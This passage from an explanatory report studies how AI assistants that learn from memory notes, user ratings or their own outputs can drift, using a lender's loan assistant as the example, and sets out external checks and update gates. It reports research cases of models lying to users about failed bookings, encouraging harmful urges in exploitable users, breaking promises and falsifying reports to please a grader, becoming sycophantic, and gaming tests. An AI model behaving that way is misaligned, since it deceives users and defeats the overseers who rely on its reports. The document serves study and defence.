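The misleading notes did most of their damage in the first round. After that, storing the models' own answers did not make things worse on average, but adding the biased feedback did. For a lender, this suggests that the reactions the module stores may matter more than the number of notes. Three rounds are too few to rule out slower drift. The researchers also chose the starting notes to mislead, so the high rates don't measure how often an ordinary memory would cause harm.

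A second test had 83 cases in which agents used tools such as email. The average unsafe rate rose from 76% to 84% over the three rounds even without biased feedback, but this is not good evidence that the notes caused the increase. With no memory at all, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 78% to 89%, and another model's rose from 77% to 88%. The later tasks were probably harder to do safely.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, measured social bias directly. They simulated 100 exchanges in which a user asked ordinary academic questions. In up to 30% of them, the user included a prejudiced story with the question, such as one that blamed a particular group for a setback at work. The harness stored every exchange. Every 20 exchanges, they asked the model to score people from 0 to 100 on matters such as creditworthiness and salary,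 using descriptions that differed only in the person's group.

They measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. If three groups average 50, 60 and 70, the bias is

√((10² + 0² + 10²) / 3) ≈ 8.2

and if all groups have the same average, it is zero. After 80 exchanges, DeepSeek-V3.1's bias had risen by 5.65 points with one memory system and by 1.72 with another. With the first system, Claude Haiku 3's rose by only 0.72. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash also stayed fairly stable.

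Prejudice about one subject often spread to others. When Ma and colleagues restricted the stories to a single type of prejudice, bias rose in about 70% of the other areas they measured, whereas random variation alone would raise it in about half. For example, stories that portrayed poor people as unreliable were often followed by lower scores for racial minorities in hiring. Prejudice about age was an exception and often reduced other biases. A lender that finds a prejudiced note about employment gaps therefore has reason to check its decisions for other biases too.

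### Repairing a store

The simplest repair is to tell the agent how to use its memory. Shao and colleagues tried this on a coding agent whose refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4% after it built up a memory. When they told the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision, the rate rose to 66.9%, which recovered less than a third of the loss.

Letting the model correct its notes worked better in tests by Xie and colleagues. With biased users, 80% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's third-round answers were unsafe. A general safety instruction reduced this to 66%. Adding a web search and a tool for rewriting misleading notes reduced it to 30%. The search may have been essential, because it gave the model evidence from outside its memory. Most models became worse at spotting misleading notes as the rounds went on.

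A separate model with no memory of its own can also inspect the notes and label any prejudice before the assistant uses them. When Ma and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the inspector, the rise shrank from 5.65 points to 2.55. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the rise was 6.25 points. Llama was not good at recognising prejudiced stories, even though it had been hard to influence with them.

It may be easier to write better notes in the first place. The instructions from *ReasoningBank* ask for a lesson from every failure, which encourages a model to find one even when the failure was bad luck. Nakayashiki replaced them with one instruction that covered both successes and failures and let the model conclude that nothing needed to change. The fresh sessions then chose the worse tool in 3.1% of runs instead of 11.6%. Asking the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand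 had a smaller effect (7.5%). Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4, so a lender would have to test the wording on its own model.

Someone could also deliberately plant harmful notes in a store that accepts text from applicants or websites. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that even legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than its origin justifies. For example, a note about verifying one applicant's irregular income may be reasonable for that file but unfair as a rule for everyone who is self-employed.

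Deleting a bad note may not be enough. If the lender deletes the original lesson about employment gaps, the 66 notes that followed from it remain, and the harness will keep retrieving them. Chen and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers and found little evidence on how to repair notes derived from a bad one. The harness could make repair easier by recording, for each note, which earlier notes were in the prompt when the module wrote it.

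The lender can measure how much the notes contribute to a bias by running the same paired test twice, once with the store in use and once with it empty. If the assistant penalises employment gaps only when it has its notes, emptying the store will remove that bias, along with the useful lessons.

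## Learning from users' reactions and from its own outputs

Notes help only if the harness retrieves them and the assistant follows them. A lender could instead train the assistant on records of its past work, which builds the lessons into its weights. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the assistant learns depends on the source of the scores, which could be users' ratings, the model's own judgement, or later events such as whether borrowers repay.

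ChatGPT adapts to a user by storing notes about them and using those notes in later conversations. OpenAI also changes the model's weights from one version to the next by training partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024.

In 2016, years before ChatGPT, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from the public, and took it offline within a day because users had got it to post racist messages.

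### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other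 changes.

A small calculation shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the total scores are

honest: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.9 − 0.6w

flattering: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.7 + 0.2w

The honest answer wins as long as w is below 0.25. Above that, training favours flattery, although the main signal still prefers honesty.

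OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. OpenAI decided to release the update because users had reacted positively.

That trial was poor evidence, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on it. A lender would make the same mistake if it trained its assistant on loan officers' ratings and then judged the new version by asking the officers how they liked it.

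OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even if users liked the new model. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions.

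A lender couldn't count on such a quick discovery, because a biased denial is much harder to recognise than an absurdly flattering reply.

### When a rating is informative

OpenAI still considers user ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and feedback from users helped it notice the sycophancy.

A rating is most informative when the user can recognise a mistake and has nothing to gain from the mistake. A loan applicant knows their own income, so a complaint that the assistant's letter misstates it is good evidence of an error. The applicant's opinion of the decision is much weaker evidence of whether the decision was right. Suppose 90% of approved applicants give a thumbs-up and only 20% of denied ones do. The assistant could then raise its average rating by approving people regardless of whether they can repay.

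The lender could still learn something by comparing ratings only among denied applicants, who all received the same bad news. If one way of explaining a denial gets better ratings than another, it may be clearer or just more flattering, so someone would have to check that the better-rated letters state the reasons correctly.

### Learning which users to please

A model can also learn to treat users differently according to how they give ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations that another model, playing the user, had rated especially good or bad.

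In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. The model at first gave safe answers almost everywhere, but harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training.

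The researchers then had only a small share of the users reward this encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. The descriptions often implied that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect did not require that clue.

Suppose a lender has 50 loan officers with equal workloads, and one of them gives top ratings when the assistant approves weak applications. If the assistant learns to approve 30 percentage points more of that officer's files, the lender's overall approval rate rises by only 0.6 points. A random check of 50 files has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none from that officer. Comparing approval rates by officer would be more likely to reveal the problem, but the lender would first have to think of making that comparison.

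Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the manipulative models. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the tests showed no difference. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made the models look safer on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. When the researchers had a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A reflection module that relied on that reasoning would probably have failed to flag the advice.

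These are early results with small models (the largest had 27 billion weights), and the researchers designed the users to be exploitable. However, Williams and colleagues cite some support from real people, a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who evaluated them. A milder version of the problem later appeared in a real product with the GPT-4o update, though OpenAI did not report that the model targeted particular users. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes a related risk, that people choose between models based on their politics and their feedback then makes the models more different.

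### Training on the majority answer

A lender could avoid the problem of biased raters by having the assistant produce its own training signal. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested a simple way to do this on mathematics problems, without giving the model the correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer served as the label. Solutions that reached this answer got a reward of 1 and the others got 0.

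At first this worked surprisingly well. With each of three sets of training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on unseen problems roughly doubled at its peak. On two of the sets, the method did about as well as training with the correct answers. On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the model's reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to end nearly every response with the same answer, whatever the problem.

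This happens because the reward measures agreement, and a model agrees with itself perfectly if it always gives the same answer. A loan assistant trained this way could get a perfect score by denying every applicant.

The model can also become more confident without learning anything. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens to the probability p of the majority answer. If training kept rewarding that answer until it had no further effect, the new probability would be

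p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and grows as training allows larger departures from the old model. This multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by k. Suppose k is 2 and the assistant denies a borderline application in 55% of its attempts. After successive rounds, it denies the application 71%, 83%, 91%, 95% and 98% of the time. It has received no new information about the applicant. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction.

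A small bias can have a large effect on a borderline file. If the assistant approves it 52% of the time for one religious group and 48% for another, the majority answer is "approve" for the first group and "deny" for the second. After five rounds, the approval rates are about 97% and 3%. On a clearer file, with rates of 92% and 88%, both rates move towards 100% and the gap closes. The average gap over all files could grow, shrink or stay the same, depending on how many are borderline. A lender that looked only at the average could miss that the bias now decided the outcome for some applicants.

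In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence. In 22 cases it became more confident in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. They also compared five ways of deriving rewards from a model's own outputs, and with all five, accuracy rose and then fell. Better settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also reports that such rewards failed under long training for every model tested except one specialised in mathematics. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model reasoned correctly but gave "0" as its final answer because that answer had become the consensus.

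The simplest protection is to stop training before accuracy starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the training problems, about 170, and used their correct answers to find the point where accuracy peaked. A lender would need a similar set of loan files with decisions known to be right, and those decisions couldn't come from the assistant itself.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

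Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why training on wrong answers helps at all. Each training step adds up the weight changes computed from a large batch of problems, 256 in their main experiment. Problems with wrong labels push the weights in wrong directions, but these pushes largely cancel out if each is in a different direction. As in a random walk, 64 unrelated pushes of equal size add up to only about 8 (√64) times the size of one push, whereas 64 pushes in the same direction add up to 64 times.

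To test this, Wilson and colleagues changed some of the correct grades and measured the direction of the resulting update. A score of 1 means the update has the same direction as training with correct grades, 0 means the two directions are unrelated, and a negative score means the update moves the model away from the correct-grade direction.

| Share of grades changed | Changed at random | Changed by a shared rule |
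| --- | --- | --- |
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. The shared rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. At the same error rate, random errors did no detectable harm to the direction of learning, while errors that followed a rule ruined it. Errors in majority votes did little damage because they were about as unrelated to each other as random errors.

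This is a problem for correcting bias because a biased assistant keeps making the same error, as it does with the success labels in an experience memory. Its wrong labels would push the weights in the same direction, and a larger batch wouldn't cancel them. Wilson and colleagues tested only mathematics, but they expect majority labels to fail where a model has the same misconception on many problems. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result consistent with this from Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that political bias intensified over repeated rounds of training on a model's own outputs, even when they prevented the general collapse in quality.

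Majority training can correct some answers. Before training, the majority answer of Wilson and colleagues' model was wrong on 66 hard problems that were not used in the training. Afterward, it was correct on 13 of them. But most of the benefit came from the model giving its majority answer more often on the first try. On a test of 500 problems, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 26.2 points gained from training with correct answers. The accuracy of the majority answer rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 points from training with correct answers.

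The two research groups disagree about one possible repair, taking the labels from a frozen copy of the original model. Shafayat and colleagues found that this kept training stable and worked about as well. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels delivered much less of the useful update. Frozen labels would prevent the drift towards a single answer, but they would still contain any bias the original model had.

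### Learning what the grader wants

A more capable grader doesn't remove the problem, because the model can learn to do whatever the grader rewards. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer intended, since a model that seeks reward then behaves like one that follows the developer's intent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by giving models false beliefs about what the grader rewarded and what the developer wanted.

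Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Any difference in behaviour between the copies would show whether the model followed the grader's wishes or the leaders'.

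In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then complete a programming task that was hard to finish without it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

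The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models sided more often with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, their choices changed much less, which makes it less likely that the later versions were just better at absorbing the documents. The increase was smaller or uncertain on some tasks, and the models tested were not the versions of o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

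If a reflection module scores the assistant's decisions during training, the assistant might treat applicants equally because it has learned that the module rewards this. It could then behave differently if the lender switched to a grader that rewarded fast decisions, or if the assistant concluded that nobody was grading. Good scores during training can't rule this out.

### The repayments a lender never sees

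Repayment seems like a better signal because a model can't get borrowers to repay by flattering them or agreeing with them, but a lender observes repayment only for the loans it makes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person, and judges don't release people at random.

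Suppose the members of some group would repay 80% of the time, but the assistant believes the figure is 60%. It approves only applicants it considers more than 70% likely to repay, so it denies everyone in the group. After 1,000 applications, the estimate is still 60%, and a reflection module that looked for mistaken denials would find none on record.

The opposite mistake, overestimating a group's repayment rate, is corrected as loans default. If the assistant estimates 80% and the true rate is 60%, it approves the applications, about 40 of every 100 loans default, and it lowers its estimate. Learning from repayments therefore tends to correct estimates that are too high but not those that are too low.

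The pessimism can come from bad luck rather than prejudice. Suppose a lender continues lending to a group only if at least eight of its first ten borrowers repay. A group with a true repayment rate of 80% has about a 32% chance of failing this test. The lender then stops lending to the group and never discovers the mistake.

Standard statistical corrections often don't help, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. These corrections typically give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the denied ones, but if the assistant has denied everyone in a group, there are no approved applicants from that group.

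In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out how far such a loop can go when a system keeps learning from data from the places it selects. Their model is an urn of red and black balls that represent recorded crimes in two neighbourhoods. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides where the only police officer goes. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. Each recorded crime therefore makes the officer more likely to return to that neighbourhood and record more crime there.

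If the neighbourhoods have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the share of visits to the second approaches 100%. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting balls and luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. If the officer chose neighbourhoods at random instead, the records would converge on the true rates.

Information that arrives regardless of the system's choices weakens the feedback loop. In the urn model, residents also report crimes, whether or not the officer is there. If the two neighbourhoods have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the first should get about 48% of the visits. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 46% if residents' reports have half the weight in the data, but only 38% if they have a tenth of the weight.

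The closest equivalent for a lender would be repayment records from other lenders. Some applicants the assistant denies will borrow elsewhere, and their records could show that it was too pessimistic. These records help less if the other lenders have the same bias, and applicants who found another loan may be better risks than those who didn't.

### What 50 random loans can show

A lender can also collect the missing evidence itself. If 1,000 members of the group apply, it could approve 5% of them at random and record what happens. With a true repayment rate of 80%, about 40 of the 50 borrowers would repay. The usual 95% confidence interval is

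0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.80 ± 0.11

or about 69% to 91%. This excludes the assistant's estimate of 60%. Luck still matters, but with a true rate of 80%, a sample of this size would exclude 60% about nine times out of ten.

The interval just includes the 70% approval threshold, so the lender would have good evidence that the assistant was wrong, but slightly less than is usually required to conclude that the group qualifies. If 200 random loans had the same repayment rate, the interval would be about 74% to 86%, which would be enough to conclude that too.

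The selection has to be random. If loan officers picked the 50 applicants who seemed most reliable and 80% of them repaid, that would be weak evidence about the other 950. Officers may also rely on impressions they don't record, in which case no later analysis could fully correct for their choices.

About 10 of the 50 borrowers in the test would default, and about 20 would have if the assistant's estimate had been right. The lender could lose money on these loans, and a borrower who defaults may lose a home. The lender could reduce this risk by drawing the sample only from applicants just below the threshold, but the results would then apply only to people like them. It could also make smaller and shorter loans, which would give results sooner than mortgages, since a borrower might default on a mortgage years later. The lender would then have to judge whether people who repay a small loan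 would also repay a large one.

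## External checks and the decision to accept an update

Repayments on randomly approved loans can take years to arrive, but a reflection module may propose a new note every day. A lender needs much faster checks that are as independent of the assistant's opinion as repayments are, so that it can decide whether a note should affect tomorrow's applications.

### What makes a check external

An external check uses evidence about the assistant's behaviour that doesn't come from the judgement under test, such as a test result, an observed outcome, a human review or a fixed set of paired cases. Suppose the module writes a note about self-employed applicants, and the same model then rereads the same files and approves the note. That approval is not an external check, because any bias that shaped the note can also shape the approval.

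A paired test is external even though the assistant makes all the decisions in it, because a program counts how the decisions differ and the assistant doesn't judge whether they are fair. The test would no longer be external if the module chose the pairs, since the module could leave out the features that bias the assistant.

A model's finished work can often fail an external test, even when the task has a definite answer. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports on 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 programming tasks. One model submitted finished work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external test.

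Self-review is still useful for finding files that deserve a closer look. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for signs of misuse right after it responds. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026 the method has also found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and Anthropic uses it as one of several layers of defence. Small biases may be harder to find this way because, unlike a request for help with a cyberattack, they aren't visible in a single conversation.

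The table lists a lender's options, from the most independent to the least.

| Check | Independence | Cost | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repayment of randomly approved loans | High | High, with a long wait | Wrong denials in the groups sampled |
| Files with a definite right answer | High | Low | Arithmetic, missing documents, fixed limits |
| Frozen paired cases | High, if the module has no part in writing them | Low per run, once somebody has written them | Only the listed features |
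| Human review | Fairly high, if reviewers don't see the module's verdict | High per file | Anything visible in a file, but few files |
| Judges from other model families | Partial | Low | Anything visible in a file, in large numbers |
| Monitors that read the assistant's activations | Uncertain | Access to the activations | Possibly influences that the assistant never mentions |

Paired cases and files with a definite answer are the best basis for accepting or rejecting an update, because they are independent and quick to run. People can then read some of the changed decisions, and repayments can reveal mistakes that the faster checks missed.

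### From proposal to decision

Suppose the module proposes the note "Apply the same debt-to-income limit whatever the applicant's religion". The lender could handle it in five steps:

1. Freeze the tests. Before the module starts work, people write paired cases for each listed feature and collect ordinary files with decisions known to be right. They store both sets where neither the assistant nor the module can read them.
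2. Quarantine the change. The harness adds the note, or loads the retrained weights, only in a copy of the assistant that handles no real applications.
3. Test before and after. A program runs the current version and the copy on the same cases, with the settings that the lender uses in practice.
4. Apply a rule written in advance. For example, the update must reduce the bias it targets, keep every other listed bias below 3 percentage points, and decide ordinary files about as well as before.
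5. Keep the old version. The harness saves the previous notes and weights so that the lender can restore them if a problem appears later.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, tested similar safeguards on models that repair short Python programs. In one experiment, they made a model keep revising each program even when it was already correct. With up-to-date test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two, although 84.7% had been correct at some point. Because the model overwrote some correct programs, the lender should keep the last version that passed.

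Test results can also do harm when they come from a different version. Gao and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model correct programs, along with lists of failures from earlier, faulty versions. The model broke 34 of the 135 programs, compared with 4 when the results were current. A lender could make a similar mistake by testing a note in March, rewording it in April and still relying on the March result. The harness should label each result with the exact notes and weights it applies to, and require a new test when either changes.

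The researchers then tried a full gate on a smaller model. The gate accepted a revision only if the program passed a set of tests, and otherwise kept the last good version. This eliminated all the observed damage to correct programs, but the model also repaired fewer faulty ones. The policy missed its target of reducing unsafe results without losing more than 5 percentage points of sound ones. In separate experiments on 24 bugs from real software projects, the researchers found no statistically significant effects. A gate can protect a working assistant, but a lender should expect it to block some real improvements too.

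A gate also has to be able to block an update. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead. The lender can test its gate by submitting a deliberately biased note and checking that the harness keeps it out. A module that can edit the assistant's notes should also have no permission to edit the backup. In a database incident that Jarmak describes, the same access covered both the main data and the recovery data.

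### How many pairs the test needs

The number of pairs depends on how small a bias the lender wants to detect and how often decisions flip. If f is the share of pairs that flip and s is the shift, McNemar's test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / s²

pairs. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of flagging an unbiased version, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size s (the test's power). If 9% of pairs flip and the lender wants to detect a shift of 3 points,

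n = 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.03² ≈ 780

With only 100 pairs, the test would detect this bias about 17% of the time.

A small test can therefore make almost any update look safe. If the measured shift is zero, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.1 points with 780 pairs, but ±5.9 points with 100. It is safer to accept an update only if the whole interval lies within the 3-point limit. With 780 pairs, this rule would accept only about 60% of updates that have no bias, and with 1,570 pairs about 95%.

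Testing many updates raises the same problem as testing many features. With 20 harmless updates, each tested at the 5% level, the lender again has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each update to 0.25%.

But a stricter threshold also makes real biases harder to detect. With 780 pairs, the power to detect a 3-point shift falls from 80% to about 41%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 1,490 pairs. A lender that used the stricter threshold without adding pairs would reject fewer harmless notes but accept more biased ones, and accepting a biased note is the worse mistake.

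The stricter acceptance rule also has this problem. An update whose true bias is exactly 3 points would pass about 2.5% of the time, so with 20 such updates there is about a 40% chance that at least one would pass. Testing a month's notes as one batch reduces the number of tests, and if the batch fails, the lender can split it to find the cause. However, two notes with opposite effects could cancel out in a batch test, so neither would be detected.

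Showing that an update changed a bias takes more pairs than showing that a bias exists, because the measured shifts of the old and new versions each have their own random error. Detecting a 3-point change takes about 1,570 pairs, twice as many as before, if the two versions flip unrelated pairs, and fewer if they mostly flip the same ones.

The limit should apply to the total bias as well as to the change since the last update. Suppose each of five updates adds 1 point. A test with 780 pairs has only about a 15% chance of flagging a 1-point shift, so several of these updates could easily pass. After the fifth, the total is 5 points, which the same test would almost certainly detect.

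### When the module learns the test

A module can adapt to a test without reading it, because each acceptance or rejection gives it some information about the test. Suppose a biased note has a 20% chance of passing. If the module submits ten reworded versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The real chance is probably lower, because reworded versions tested on the same cases would get similar results. But the module could also find a wording that removes the bias only on those cases.

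The lender can make this harder by limiting the number of attempts and telling the module only whether it passed, not which cases it failed. It can also keep a second set of pairs in reserve for occasional use. If the assistant shows little bias on the regular set but clearly more on the reserve set, the updates have probably fitted the regular set, and the lender needs to replace that set.

The assistant may also recognise the test cases, as the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment did when they saw matched copies side by side. The harness should therefore send the two versions of a file in separate conversations, in the same format as real applications.

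### Whether more judges help

A paired test can't show whether a denial letter is clear or gives a good reason. A model can grade the letters cheaply, but Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that model judges can favour models from their own developer. An obvious remedy is to use a panel of judges from several developers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this favouritism with four open model families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers.

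All four families' answers received more support from their own family's judge than from the other three judges, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen (62.0% versus 54.4%) and Yi. The researchers compared different judges on the same family's answers because comparing one judge's support for different families can mislead. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than the other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed almost no preference for Yi's, but the panel as a whole also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest.

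When one judge on a panel came from the same model family as one of the candidates, the panel reached a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. The order of the answers mattered even more, and swapping it changed the judges' pick 55.4% of the time. Choosing at random would change the pick 50% of the time, so some judges must have been choosing by position. These judges are older open models, and stronger ones may be more consistent, but a lender can easily check by running every comparison in both orders.

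If a lender compares two versions of its own assistant, a judge model's favouritism towards its own family should mostly cancel out, because both versions belong to the same family. The favouritism could still affect the result if the update changed the assistant's style. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and that this accounted statistically for much of their preference for it. An update that made the assistant's letters more predictable to the judge might therefore score better even if the letters were no better.

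Balancing the panel doesn't make its members independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), their number of effectively independent votes is

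k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates were right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the sentences they judged were ambiguous, so an error may only mean that the panel sided with a minority of people. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel's nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

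Kohli also tested the usual fixes. Using only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9, as did asking the full panel to reason step by step. The two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

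Requiring two judges to approve an update therefore gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent. Suppose each judge wrongly approves 20% of bad updates. Both would approve 4% of them if their errors were independent, but about 10% if the errors had a correlation of 0.39.

A judge should also not see an earlier verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with these prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed texts 22 percentage points less often, and GPT-4.1 14 points less often.

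In a test on human-labelled business data, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgements into the wrong label. A warning to disregard the earlier verdict didn't reduce the overall effect on scores, though it somewhat improved accuracy on the business data. The harness should remove the module's verdict before passing the file to another model.

### Showing reviewers the right files

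People can be influenced in the same way. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what share of UN members were African. The typical estimate was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65. Human reviewers should therefore also judge a file before they learn the module's decision.

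Reviewers also see too few files. In an example from Jarmak, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two. If a reviewer misses one of the two, the measured detection rate drops from 100% to 50%. Jarmak suggests drawing equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items, then weighting the results to reflect how common each kind is.

To check an update, the lender can have people read the decisions that changed. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 200 of 10,000 past applications. A random sample of 100 files would include about two of these. Suppose reviewers instead read 100 of the 200, without knowing which decision is the new one. If they prefer the old decision in 30, the update probably made about 60 of the 10,000 decisions worse. This method can't find mistakes that both versions make, so reviewers should also read some files where the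 decision stayed the same.

High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove they are careful, because two people who approve everything agree perfectly. The lender could mix in decisions it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. A program should also check whether the changed decisions favour one group.

### Updates that stop deciding

A paired test for religious bias can give a perfect score to an update that harms every applicant who mentions a religion. Suppose the test compares applications that differ only in which religion they mention, and the updated model refers every application that mentions a religion to a human instead of deciding it. Both applications in each pair are referred, so the test measures no bias, even though these applicants wait for a review that others don't need.

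The test should therefore count approvals, denials and undecided cases in each group, before and after the update. These counts would reveal uneven refusals like those of Claude 3 Opus, as well as a rise in denials for everyone.

The lender can use ordinary files to find new refusals unrelated to the paired features. If the new version decides all 300 files in a sample that the old version could decide, its rate of new refusals is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce no refusals in only about 5% of such tests (0.99³⁰⁰). The lender would need 300 files for each group or type of loan it wanted to check separately.

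### Monitors that read internal activity

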